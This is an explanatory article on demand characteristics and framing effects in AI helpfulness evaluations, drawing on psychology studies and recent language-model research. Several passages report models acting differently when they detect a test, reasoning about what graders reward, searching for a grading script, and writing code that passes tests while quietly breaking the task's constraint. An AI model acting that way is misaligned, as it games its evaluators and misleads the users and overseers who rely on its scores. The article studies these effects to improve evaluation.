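# Demand characteristics and framing effects in evaluations of AI assistant helpfulness

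## What are demand characteristics and framing effects?

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and does tasks for its users. Its developers and customers usually evaluate how helpful it is by giving it a set of tasks and having people or other models score its responses. The score depends partly on the assistant and partly on the wording around the tasks, since a person or model reading that wording may infer what the evaluator hopes to find.

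These terms come from psychologists, who met the same problem in experiments on people. *Demand characteristics* are the cues in a study that let the subject infer what the researcher expects or wants. An *experimenter demand effect* is the change in behaviour when the subject acts on that inference. A *framing effect* is a change in response caused by a different description of the same task or system.

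### Orne's "good subject"

Martin Orne, a hypnosis researcher at Harvard Medical School, wanted to test whether a hypnotist has more control over a person than an experimenter has over someone fully awake. He needed a task that waking people would refuse or soon give up, but he reported in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962) that he could not find one. In one task, subjects added neighbouring pairs of random digits, 224 additions to a sheet, from a stack of about 2,000 sheets. The experimenter took away the subject's watch and promised to return eventually. The subject was still working five and a half hours later, when the experimenter gave up. In a more frustrating version, subjects drew a card after each sheet, and every card told them to tear the sheet into at least thirty-two pieces and start the next. They also continued for hours, and said afterwards that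 they had taken the task for an endurance test or something similar.

Orne admitted that these were informal pilots with three or four people to a group. They also show obedience, since a subject who adds digits for five hours is doing what the experimenter asked. Orne went on to make a different and larger claim, that subjects also do things nobody has asked of them once they have worked out what would make the study succeed. He reasoned that volunteers share the experimenter's belief that the research is worthwhile, so they want their own part in it to be useful. A useful subject, Orne's "good subject", is one whose behaviour supports the hypothesis. He noticed that people often asked at the end whether they had ruined the experiment.

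Cues to an experiment's purpose can come from campus rumour, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner, the laboratory or the procedure. For example, anyone who takes the same test twice, with some treatment in between, will gather that the experimenter expects a change. What counts as a cue depends on the subject, so a purpose that is clear to psychology undergraduates may be unclear to army personnel. Orne also suspected, but did not claim to have shown, that cues influence subjects most when they convey the purpose without being obvious. Subjects who become fully conscious of what the experimenter wants tend to try too hard to be honest, which can shift the result in the opposite direction.

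Orne's laboratory produced better evidence by running a sensory deprivation study without any sensory deprivation. Subjects signed release forms, saw a red panic button, and then sat for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. Ten control subjects spent four hours in the same conditions, except that they had no panic button and knew they were controls. Thirteen of 14 measures differed between the groups in the direction Orne had predicted, six of them significantly at a lenient 10% threshold. Cues that suggested a deprivation experiment had alone produced some of the effects that researchers had attributed to deprivation.

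### Neighbouring effects

Several other effects can change an assistant's score without changing what it can do, and people often confuse them with demand characteristics. A hypothetical test helps to distinguish them. A user asks an assistant to fix the grammar in an email to a landlord, and the email gives the moving-out date as 31 June. June has 30 days, so a helpful assistant might point out the error.

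A demand effect occurs if the assistant mentions the date only because the evaluator wrote in its instructions that the test measures whether assistants catch mistakes their users overlook.

Suppose the evaluator keeps the request and the email the same but labels the job "copy-editing" in one version and "helping a tenant" in another, without stating an expectation. If the assistant mentions the date more often under the second label, that is a framing effect. Framing and demand effects can be hard to separate because a label can also hint at what the evaluator wants, but some evidence from people suggests that framing can affect responses even without a wish to please. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) repeated a well-known study in which people read a news article about a white supremacist group's request to hold a rally. Readers were more willing to allow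 the rally when the article stressed free speech. Telling them in advance what the researchers expected to find did not detectably change the size of this effect.

An *expectation effect*, or placebo effect, is a change in a person's ratings or performance caused by what someone led them to expect of a system. For example, volunteers might rate the same corrected email higher when they believe a new flagship model wrote it.

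Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. A volunteer who feels careless for missing the wrong date might claim that he would have spotted it anyway and mark the assistant's correction as unnecessary. This would lower the helpfulness score, which illustrates Mummolo and Peterson's point that the socially desirable answer may or may not be the one the researcher wants.

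The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that one is being observed, whatever the observer hopes to see. Users who know that researchers will read their conversations might write longer and clearer requests, which would lead the assistant to do better work. A related term, *evaluation awareness*, applies when the assistant is the one being observed. It means that a model distinguishes between being tested and being used, in its internal states, words or behaviour.

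Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, tried to isolate a cue of this kind. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces with the help of a chatbot, and a yellow banner warned about half of them that an AI detection tool would analyse their submissions. The banner did not hint at what a good submission would look like. Both groups knew they were in a study, so the comparison measures only the added effect of the warning. Judges who read the pieces in pairs picked the warned writer's as the human-written one 54.13% of the time. The texts in both groups were almost entirely chatbot output, and Tabach found no measurable difference in style. The result is fragile because the significance test treats 1,999 judgments as independent when they concern only 41 documents. The study also measured whether a text reads as human, which is quite different from whether an assistant helped.

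The labels are worth keeping separate because the problems they describe have different remedies. Hiding the model's name from raters addresses their expectations of it, but not the effect of a leading sentence in the assistant's instructions. Removing that sentence doesn't make users less aware that they are being watched.

### Where a cue can enter an evaluation

A helpfulness evaluation has six parts, and a cue can get in at each of them.

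| Part | What it is | A cue that can enter there |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the assistant receives before the user's first message | A sentence that states what the test measures, or that the conversation is a test |
| Task | The problem to solve, with any files that belong to it | A planted mistake so conspicuous that it gives away the purpose |
| User | The person or program that writes the requests | A hint, a complaint or a leading question |
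| Assistant | The model under test, with any tools it can use | Familiarity from training with the format of a well-known test |
| Judge | The person or model that scores the responses | The assistant's name, or a remark that one response comes from an improved version |
| Rubric | The written criteria for the score | Wording that describes the result the evaluator hopes for |

The familiarity a model gains from training is like the campus rumour Orne described. The subject brings it to the test, so inspecting the test materials will not reveal it.

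In many evaluations, language models also fill the human roles. A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the user. The evaluator gives it a character, a goal and some facts, and it talks to the assistant as a customer or a student might. This is cheaper than recruiting people, and the evaluator can repeat the conversation hundreds of times. However, the simulated user can leak information about the test to the assistant. In the landlord test, its script has to include the wrong date, and perhaps an explanation that the tenant has not noticed it. If the simulated user then writes "does everything look right to you?", the test no longer measures whether the assistant offers help without being asked.

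An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores an assistant's responses or picks the better of two, usually using written criteria called a *rubric*. A rubric for the landlord email might give one point for correct grammar, one for preserving the tenant's meaning and two for pointing out the date. Choosing these weights means deciding what counts as helpful, and an evaluator who has built an assistant to volunteer corrections will be tempted to make the last item worth more.

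A cue that reaches the assistant can change its behaviour and so change the transcript, while a cue that reaches only the judge changes the score given to the same transcript. An evaluator can detect the effect of a judge's cue by rescoring old transcripts without it, but has to run the test again to detect the effect of a cue to the assistant.

### Help unasked and help on request

The gap between what Orne observed (people do what experimenters ask) and what he inferred (people do what experimenters silently hope for) has a close parallel in the testing of assistants. *Spontaneous helpfulness* is useful help that neither the user nor the system prompt requested. *Prompted helpfulness* is help that follows an explicit request, or an instruction to be helpful in that particular way. The *prompting gap* is the difference between them on the same tasks:

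prompting gap = prompted rate − spontaneous rate

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator plants one mistake in each of 100 emails. When users ask only for a grammar check, the assistant points out 30 of the mistakes. When they add "and tell me if anything else looks wrong", it points out 85. The prompting gap is 55 percentage points. The higher figure shows that the assistant can find most of the mistakes, and the lower one shows how often it mentions them without being asked.

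A demand cue creates a case between requested and spontaneous help. Nobody asks the assistant for corrections, but something in the prompt reveals that the evaluator is looking for them, and the assistant points out, say, 60% of the errors. An evaluator who overlooks the cue will report that 60% as spontaneous helpfulness, and the transcripts may look normal.

A score is inflated only relative to the situation that the evaluator wants it to predict. If a company gives the assistant a standing instruction to flag mistakes, 85% is the right forecast for that company's users, while 30% is the right forecast for people who type into a bare chat window. Orne made the equivalent point about laboratories using the psychologist Egon Brunswik's term *ecological validity*, which concerns how well a result carries over to situations outside the experiment. Evaluators often use a *neutral frame* as their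 comparison, which is a version of the prompt that doesn't mention testing or deployment. A neutral frame is convenient but not necessarily realistic, since many assistants in actual use run under long instructions from the company that offers them.

### How strong are demand effects in people?

Orne held that every experiment has demand characteristics and that they always have some effect. In recent studies, researchers have mostly found it hard to produce the effect on purpose.

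Mummolo and Peterson ran five surveys with more than 12,000 respondents and repeated five published experiments, the rally study among them. A random share of respondents received a *demand treatment*, a deliberate statement of what the researcher expects, which the researcher adds to measure how far behaviour moves. Mummolo and Peterson then calculated a difference between two differences:

(treatment − control, among people told the hypothesis) − (treatment − control, among people told nothing)

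If respondents help the researcher along, the effect under study should be larger among those who know the hypothesis. In one experiment, people chose between news items from different outlets, and some first read that the researchers were testing for a preference for outlets friendly to their own party. This raised the share who could later pick the hypothesis from a list by 19 percentage points, but it did not make people favour the friendly outlets more. If anything, they favoured them slightly less, which is consistent with Orne's remark about obvious cues, but the decline did not recur in a second survey.

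Mummolo and Peterson offered some respondents a $0.25 bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased the effect under study by 14 percentage points in an experiment on support for military force and by about five points in one on welfare, though the second result was borderline. The bonus had no detectable effect among respondents from the survey company Qualtrics.

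Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. They preregistered all three experiments, publicly fixing the plan before collecting data, and recruited 2,254 people through the online platform Prolific. The experiments were a dictator game (one person decides how to split a sum of money with another), a moral dilemma, and an intervention on attitudes towards social groups. Learning the hypothesis changed people's beliefs about what the study was testing, but not their behaviour, judgments or attitudes.

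Economists have reached a similar view. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) reports an average bound on demand effects of 0.13 standard deviations across 11 standard tasks. A recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that their impact is likely limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

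An effect that is limited on average can still be large in a particular study. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers manipulated explicit cues. On average, the cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, which is small. The prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new study would plausibly fall, runs from a moderate shift against the hypothesis (−0.46) to a large one in its favour (0.89). An evaluator who knows only the average therefore can't tell whether a cue in their test raised the score, lowered it or had no effect.

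The size of the claimed difference also matters. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested what would happen if an ill-intentioned researcher pushed subjects in opposite directions in the two conditions of an experiment. The push never eliminated or reversed a directional effect, in the laboratory or online, but in the larger online samples it sometimes produced a difference where a precise test should have found none. By the same reasoning, some careless wording probably wouldn't overturn a finding that one assistant is far more helpful than another, but it might account for a difference of a point or two.

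### Guessing the hypothesis and complying with it

Knowing what a researcher expects does not by itself change what a person does. Corneille and Lush (2022), in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, separate questions that Orne's picture of the good subject had combined: whether the participant has formed a hypothesis about the study and whether it is correct, whether the participant wants to comply with it or resist it, and how the participant does so.

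Separating these questions helps explain the survey results. A sizeable share of Mummolo and Peterson's respondents could not pick the hypothesis from a list a few minutes after reading it, and those who had understood it mostly lacked a reason to act on it. Mummolo and Peterson conclude that respondents are largely unable to produce demand effects, which seems right for the inattentive Qualtrics samples. It fits the Mechanical Turk workers less well, since some of them changed their answers when offered 25 cents, which suggests they had been able to comply but not inclined to. A language model may have neither the inattention nor the indifference that limited demand effects in these surveys, because it receives its whole prompt and its developers have trained it to satisfy requests.

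A participant who wants to help but has misread the study's purpose will push the result away from the hypothesis, while one who wants to spoil the study but has its hypothesis backwards will end up supporting it. Corneille and Lush give both cases as reasons not to treat demand as a uniform upward bias.

Their question about means matters most directly for human raters. Some participants knowingly report what they think the researcher wants to hear. Others come to have the experience the researcher led them to expect. In a 1966 experiment that Corneille and Lush describe, people had to say whether a sample of distilled water contained salt, and about 30% of participants said afterwards that they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted it. A rater who hears that an assistant has greatly improved might add a point to please the researcher, or might find the answers better when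 reading them. The score would be the same in both cases, but asking for honest ratings can only correct the first, because in the second the rater is already being honest.

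## Why would a language model respond to cues about what an evaluator wants?

Orne argued that volunteers act as good subjects because they want the research to succeed. A language model could respond to the same cues without having any motive. Suppose the system prompt for the landlord email includes the sentence "This test measures whether assistants catch mistakes their users overlook", and the assistant then points out that June has no 31st day. At least four mechanisms could produce that correction, and they imply different predictions.

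| Mechanism | How it would produce the correction | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | The model treats the sentence as a request to look for mistakes | A plain request works at least as well as the cue, and mentioning a test adds little |
| Learned grading | Training on scored answers has favoured guesses about what graders reward | The effect grows during that training and can work against what the user asked for |
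| Recognition | The test resembles one that the model's training text describes | The effect shrinks when new content replaces the familiar material |
| Internal distinction | The model's internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, and its behaviour depends on the difference | Researchers can find the difference, and altering it changes the behaviour |

More than one of these may be at work in the same response.

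### The cue as an instruction

Developers train assistants to follow instructions, and many real instructions are indirect. A user who writes "I always miss typos" probably wants the assistant to look for typos. A model that handles such hints well would also flag the wrong date after reading what the test measures, even if it had no other information about tests.

Models tend to follow explicit directions about what to argue. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) compared explicit and implicit framings on topics such as climate change. Under the explicit framing, the models' obedience rates ranged widely, from about 0.60 to 0.85, against a baseline of 0.5. But an explicit directive leaves the model nothing to infer, so this result is weak evidence of how models respond to a wish that the evaluator only implies.

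### Learning what graders reward

After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a grader (a person, another model or a program) scores them, and the training makes behaviour that scored well more likely. One hypothesis holds that demand characteristics can arise in this process and lead to *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what earns a high score and acts on it. The argument has five steps:

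1. A model's training text includes descriptions of how developers train and test assistants, so the model starts with some knowledge of graders and common tests.
2. This knowledge doesn't make the model pursue high scores, just as knowing how dopamine works doesn't make a person pursue dopamine.
3. When a training task looks like a test, the model's written reasoning will sometimes include a guess about what the grader is looking for.
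4. Graders are imperfect. If one rewards confident answers more reliably than correct ones, a model that guesses this will outscore a model that simply does the task.
5. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to high scores, so it strengthens the guessing, although no developer intended this.

The argument doesn't require the model to have any hidden goal, whereas a model that is *scheming* behaves well during training to protect aims of its own.

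The main evidence for the hypothesis comes from a study of scheming, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI compared early and late versions of an experimental model during reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning explicitly discussed evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. In some runs, the late version speculated about which choice the scoring would reward, and in one environment it searched for the grading script.

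This fits the fifth step, but it doesn't show that the guesses raised the model's scores, which the argument requires. The same training might have increased talk about evaluation for some other reason. A scheming model would also be expected to search for the grading script, and some of the milder cases might be ordinary responsiveness to context. A better test would set the grader's criterion against the user's request, so that satisfying the grader means doing worse work. Another would check whether the guessing fades when the model has good evidence that nobody is scoring it.

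The hypothesis is therefore unproven, though researchers have begun to study reward-seeking directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied it with OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, partly using models trained for the purpose. The first problem in their follow-up list, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, is whether a reward-seeking model is harder to align at all.

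Learned grading would be the most awkward of the four mechanisms for a helpfulness score, because it can operate without any cue in the prompt. An assistant might mention the wrong date because pointing out planted mistakes has usually earned marks. It might also pad the reply with corrections the tenant has no use for.

### Recognising a famous experiment

Training text also contains descriptions of well-known experiments and their results. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested whether this matters by running five classic psychology experiments on language models with and without naming them. In the named version, the system prompt told the model, for example, that it was taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, while the unnamed version presented the same task as routine. Bose also rewrote each task with invented content to see how much of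 any effect depended on familiar material.

One of the five was the framing experiment in which people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, described either as gains or as losses. Bose measured the effect as:

framing effect = share choosing the certain option under gains − share choosing it under losses

The framing effect here is the share choosing the certain option when outcomes are described as gains, minus the share choosing it when they are described as losses. It is about 0.50 in people. For OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, it was 0.020 when the prompt did not name the experiment, because the model chose the certain option nearly every time under both descriptions. When the prompt named the experiment, the effect rose to 0.619 (99.4% under gains and 37.5% under losses).

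The conformity experiment gave an even larger difference. Solomon Asch asked people to match lines by length after several confederates had all given the same wrong answer, and about a third of the real participants went along with them. gpt-oss-120B never conformed without the name but did so in 83.3% of trials with it, and in some replies it stated the correct answer before giving the group's wrong one. Two Llama models from Meta conformed in fewer than 1% of trials either way.

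Several of Bose's results fit poorly with the idea that the model recognised these experiments and acted out the expected results. The effects were absent in the unnamed version, even though it used the textbook task, which a model with a good memory for famous experiments could have recognised without help. If the model was recalling a published result, replacing the textbook scenario with an invented one should have weakened the framing effect, but the effect grew to 0.787. Bose points out that a model could still have learned the general pattern that such experiments are supposed to show, and each version of the framing task used only one scenario.

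The clearest sign of recall came from Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt named the conformity experiment and described the model as warm and cooperative, the model conformed in 46.2% of trials with the original task and 3.8% with the invented one. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the Llama models made more errors on the invented task when working alone.

Bose also thinks the name itself may work as an instruction, since a model told that it is in a "conformity experiment" might simply do what the word "conformity" suggests. Giving the experiment the wrong name would test this, for example by telling the model that it is in a study of anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate) while giving it the conformity task. Bose has not yet run this test.

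The other experiments offer some evidence that naming an experiment isn't always enough to make gpt-oss-120B produce the expected result. Naming the sunk cost experiment, which tests whether people persist with a failing project because they have already invested in it, had no effect. Naming the anchoring experiment didn't make the model anchor on facts it already had. However, Bose's sunk cost task stated outright that continuing had poor prospects, which may have been a stronger cue than the name.

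Four of the five experiments used only gpt-oss-120B, all at a single sampling setting, and none measured how much a model helped a user. The study shows that a label can have a very large effect on one model's choices, but it does not establish which mechanism causes the effect.

### Social desirability in survey answers

In an earlier study, *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) let models infer the purpose of the questions themselves. They gave the models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. A single question gives a model little evidence of its purpose, but GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 needed only five to tell with over 90% accuracy that the questions came from a personality survey.

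As the batches grew from one question to 20, GPT-4's answers became more flattering. For example, its extraversion score rose from 3.00 to 3.74 on a five-point scale, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, the average change was 1.20 human standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores typically vary. The test used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the number is no guide to current models.

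Larger batches give a model more clues to the purpose of the questions, but a model that answers 20 questions at once may also try to make its answers consistent. To separate these effects, Salecha and colleagues gave GPT-4 one question at a time and told it that the question came from a personality survey. Its answers shifted about as much as they did with batches of five. Paraphrasing the questions made little difference, which is evidence against the model relying on memory of the exact wording. Reversing the questions, so that agreement meant the less flattering answer, cut the shift by roughly half, so some of the shift may have come from a tendency to agree with whatever the question said.

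In the later paper *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) told nine models either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. The two instructions produced large differences on ordinary rating scales, but much smaller ones when the model had to choose between two statements that were about equally flattering. This study measured how well models follow an explicit instruction to give flattering answers, whereas Salecha and colleagues measured a shift that nobody had requested.

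Other results suggest that the tendency depends on the model and on how questions are asked. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) had models simulate respondents to an American election survey. On sensitive questions, a small Llama model's answers clustered on the socially desirable option, while a larger one's split between the two extremes. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes research in which models avoided reporting less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but revealed them when asked indirectly.

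As with people, a flattering answer is not necessarily the one an evaluator hopes for. These studies show that models can detect what kind of test they are in and change their answers accordingly. A demand effect requires this, but it is not enough to show one.

### A difference inside the model

If a model behaves differently in tests, something inside it must differ between tests and ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for such a difference in six models whose internal workings are open to inspection. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Heidari and colleagues reused 16 pairs of prompts from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The two prompts in a pair differed only in whether they suggested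 a real user or an evaluator. For each layer, Heidari and colleagues calculated:

direction = average of (activations for the "user" prompt − activations for the "evaluator" prompt)

They then used this direction as a *probe*, which scores how far a new prompt's activations point towards use or towards testing. They tried it on real conversations with ChatGPT and on questions from a published honesty test. In every model, the probe at the best layer separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen test question as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

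The models rarely put this distinction into words. An LLM judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty questions. The probe's score for a question also poorly predicted whether the answer would mention testing. The correlation stayed below 0.19 and was mostly no better than that for a random direction.

Heidari and colleagues also changed the activations directly, a technique called *steering*. When they pushed the activations towards the evaluator side, the judge's score for talk about testing, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose by up to 1.5 in one model and by only 0.2 in another. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the direction can affect what a model writes. But the score is for talk about testing, and a model that mentions being tested more often might still give the tenant exactly the same help.

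The distinction seems to arise early in training. In the Olmo models, whose developers have published several stages of training, the probe already worked to some extent before the models learned to act as assistants. The probe worked better after the developers trained the models on example answers, and changed little after that. A model may therefore not need to learn from graded answers to distinguish tests from use, although such training could still affect how the model uses the distinction.

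More basically, it is unclear what the probe detects, because test questions and real conversations also differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues reduced this problem by building the probe from matched pairs, but they tested it on unmatched material, and they cite Devbunova's warning that such probes can end up tracking the format of a prompt. Behavioural experiments are needed to find out whether telling a model about a test changes what it does.

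### Ordinary sensitivity to wording

In all four mechanisms, the model responds to what a cue indicates about a test or an evaluator. A rival explanation is that models respond to almost any change in wording, and that cues about evaluators are one kind of change.

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) reports large effects from very small edits to a prompt. Seven models played a game in which each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. The prompt included a default choice, and the researchers measured how much more likely this made the model to choose that number. When the default was 26, a number no sensible strategy would lead to, GPT-5.4 chose it with a probability of 0.27 if the prompt called it "pre-selected" and said that the model could change it, and 0.88 if the prompt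 called it "pre-filled" and said that the model could keep it or choose another.

These two sentences don't seem to convey different wishes. Every version of the prompt also told the model that it was in a behavioural experiment, so awareness of being studied can't by itself explain the gap. Another edit, which told models to select whatever number they preferred, is more ambiguous. It reduced the default's average influence in this game and in a second one about contributing to a public good. The models may have been sensitive to the wording, or they may have taken the sentence as a sign that the default didn't matter to anyone. Montero-Porras and colleagues do not claim to know the mechanism.

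In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), 82 models chose between options A and B. Choosing A guaranteed survival, while choosing B meant surviving only if enough others also chose B. Two prompts described this choice without mentioning a test. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials when the prompt stated the personal risk of choosing B, and in 68.8% when it stressed that everyone would survive if a majority chose B.

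Wang and Zhang call the two prompts logically equivalent, which is nearly right. The second doesn't specify what happens in an exact tie, and it leaves the model to infer that A is always safe. Some of the gap may come from models failing to make that inference. But neither prompt hints at what an evaluator hopes for, and the 64.5-point difference is still far larger than most of the demand effects that researchers have found in people.

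Even text unrelated to the task can raise a model's score. *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) used one model to write system prompts about unrelated matters such as tone, ritual or persona, rejected any that contained vocabulary from the task, and kept refining those that scored best. With the largest of the four models tested, the final prompts averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 59.8% for a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. With the smallest model, the standard prompt did slightly better. Because these prompts were selected for high scores, an irrelevant sentence that an evaluator adds without thinking would usually have less effect.

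### Telling demand apart from wording

A change in behaviour after an evaluator adds a cue is therefore weak evidence of demand. The evidence is stronger if the change goes in a consistent direction. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) varied whether prompts mentioned gender and whether they read like test instructions, and recorded which pronouns six models favoured. The more test-like prompts moved the models towards "they" and away from "he", as one would expect if the models were adjusting their answers to appear unbiased. Gao and Kreiss themselves compare this effect to demand characteristics.

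A consistent shift across models doesn't show that they are responding to what an evaluator wants. All 11 model families in Wang and Zhang's study shifted in the same direction, some by very little, although nobody had told them what the researchers hoped to see. A phrase such as "gendered pronoun" might likewise change a model's word choice through its meaning alone.

More convincing evidence would come from reversing the evaluator's stated wish. In a hypothetical version of the landlord test, the evaluator writes ten sentences saying that the test rewards extra corrections, ten saying that it rewards leaving everything else alone, and ten about the weather. The quantity of interest is:

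demand shift = average correction rate when the test rewards corrections − average rate when it rewards restraint

Suppose the assistant points out the wrong date in 25% to 35% of emails, depending on which sentence about the weather it reads. That range shows how much wording matters by itself. If the assistant averaged 50% after reading that the evaluator wants corrections and 15% after reading that the evaluator doesn't, the difference would be hard to explain without the stated wish. If it averaged 45% in both cases, the more likely explanation would be that any mention of corrections draws attention to mistakes, whatever the evaluator wants.

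This design would not show which of the four mechanisms was responsible, because a model that reads every cue as an instruction would pass it easily. To help separate them, the evaluator could then attribute the same wish to the user, the grader, or a researcher with no influence on the score. If the model is following instructions, the user's wish should matter most. If the model follows the grader's wish even when the user has asked for the opposite, learned grading becomes more plausible. To test for recognition, the evaluator could use Bose's proposed wrong-name test and new material with the same structure.

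Asking the model what it thought the test was about would be less informative. As with people, a correct guess may not have changed its behaviour. A wrong answer, or no answer, is harder to interpret because the internal signal that Heidari and colleagues measured was only weakly related to what the models wrote.

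## Does an assistant behave differently when told it is being tested?

A language model often writes differently when its prompt implies a test. It may also refuse more or fewer requests, depending on the model. There is much less evidence that it gives better answers. Researchers have studied this by giving models the same task under different framings, although some also changed other things.

### Test-like and ordinary prompts

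*Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) compared test-like prompts with ordinary ones on gpt-oss-20B, a smaller version of the model that Bose tested. The test-like prompts had headings that resembled a marking scheme and asked the model to show its work. The ordinary prompts were casual and asked only for the answer. The model ran at medium and high settings for how much it reasons before answering.

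Three of the comparisons used arithmetic problems with a single right answer. In one, the test-like prompt also warned that someone would review the model's reasoning. In another, the test-like prompt had headings in Urdu.

| Test-like prompt | Runs per condition | Extra reasoning in characters (medium / high) | Extra correct answers (medium / high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English headings | 50 | +363 / +296 | +1 / +6 |
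| Warning of a review | 24 | about +1,300 / +1,100 | −1 / +2 |
| Urdu headings | 24 | +493 / +145 | +2 / −3 |

The model reasoned at greater length with the test-like prompts in every case, but they produced only seven more correct answers in 196 runs. In the first comparison, the share of responses containing only the answer fell by about 40 percentage points, which is unsurprising because the test-like prompt had asked for the working. Ahmed and colleagues interpret the longer responses as a sign of evaluation awareness, but a user who asked for the working without mentioning a test might have received similar responses. A casual prompt that also asked for the working would have helped to separate the two explanations.

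In another comparison, the model had to repair 19 short programs and return only the corrected code in a marked block. At the high setting, the test-like prompt raised the share of correctly formatted responses by 26 points, but not the share that passed a check on the repair itself, which looked for expected patterns in the code. A score that gave marks for format would have gone up even though the repairs were no better.

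A comparison of two stated incentives avoids part of this problem. The model was given the same arithmetic problems under two prompts, one praising caution and the other praising confident, concise answers. At the medium setting, it got 15 of 24 right under both prompts. At the high setting, it got 19 right under the cautious prompt and 16 under the confident one. Ahmed and colleagues counted four confident mistakes under the cautious prompt and eight under the confident one. These numbers are small, but they suggest that telling a model what the evaluator values can change how it presents its mistakes. This matters because users are more likely to check an answer that comes with a warning.

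### Debates under observation

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, kept the request constant and changed only a notice in the system prompt. They ran 100 sessions, 20 for each of five notices. In each session, four copies of GPT-5.2 debated for ten rounds whether AI is conscious.

The main outcome was a measure of style. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo calculated how much the ratio of different words to total words grew between the first round and the last.

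| What the notice told the models | Growth in variety of vocabulary | Average message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| You are being monitored and evaluated (by nobody in particular) | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI system is monitoring and evaluating you | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
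| University researchers are your audience but are not monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

Sessions monitored by researchers differed from sessions with no monitoring by 4.3 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The only significant difference in vocabulary was between sessions where researchers were monitoring and sessions where they were only the audience. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also suggest that human observers have a stronger effect than automated ones, but the automated condition did not differ significantly from any other.

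The effect on length was statistically clearer but very small, with messages for a passive audience about 3% longer than the rest. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo read the transcripts and found the same philosophical positions in every condition. Monitored models tended to set out their arguments in numbered lists, while unmonitored ones wrote in flowing prose. The study therefore offers some evidence that telling models about observers can affect their style, but no evidence that it improves their arguments.

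### An audience for a very small model

The largest effect on test results appeared in Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small model with 0.8 billion parameters. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave it four coding tasks with constraints that made a correct solution impossible. One asked for a program that adds up a list of any length in a fixed amount of time, without looping through the list. After the model's first attempt, Usman sent it the test results with one of eight follow-up messages. An "approval" message told the model that the whole team, including senior leaders, was watching and would judge it by its next output. The model's final code passed every visible test in 10 of 20 runs after this message, compared with 1 of 20 after a "calm" one.

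Pass rates based on 20 runs are very uncertain, and these runs were not independent, since each set of 20 consisted of four tasks repeated five times. If they had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 30% to 70% for 10 passes in 20, and about 1% to 24% for 1 in 20. Those intervals don't overlap, so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation for the difference. With repeated tasks, however, the approval message could have produced 10 passes by leading the model to pass two of the tasks every time and the other two never, so the result could depend on only two tasks. Usman gives no uncertainty intervals, and the comparison is one of many possible among eight messages and several outcomes.

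The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. The calm message told the model that nobody could satisfy the constraint honestly and asked for the most truthful answer. A model that followed this instruction would explain the difficulty instead of writing code that passes. The five messages that mentioned neither honesty nor impossibility led to between 6 and 10 full passes, so much of the apparent audience effect may come from leaving out that instruction.

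It is also unclear whether the approval message made the model more helpful. In nine runs, the code passed all the hidden tests too, which suggests that it worked but broke the constraint. The number of runs in which the model acknowledged that the task was impossible fell from seven to zero. A user who just wanted a working program would be pleased with the code, but one who needed it to meet the constraint would be misled.

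### The paired-prompt protocol

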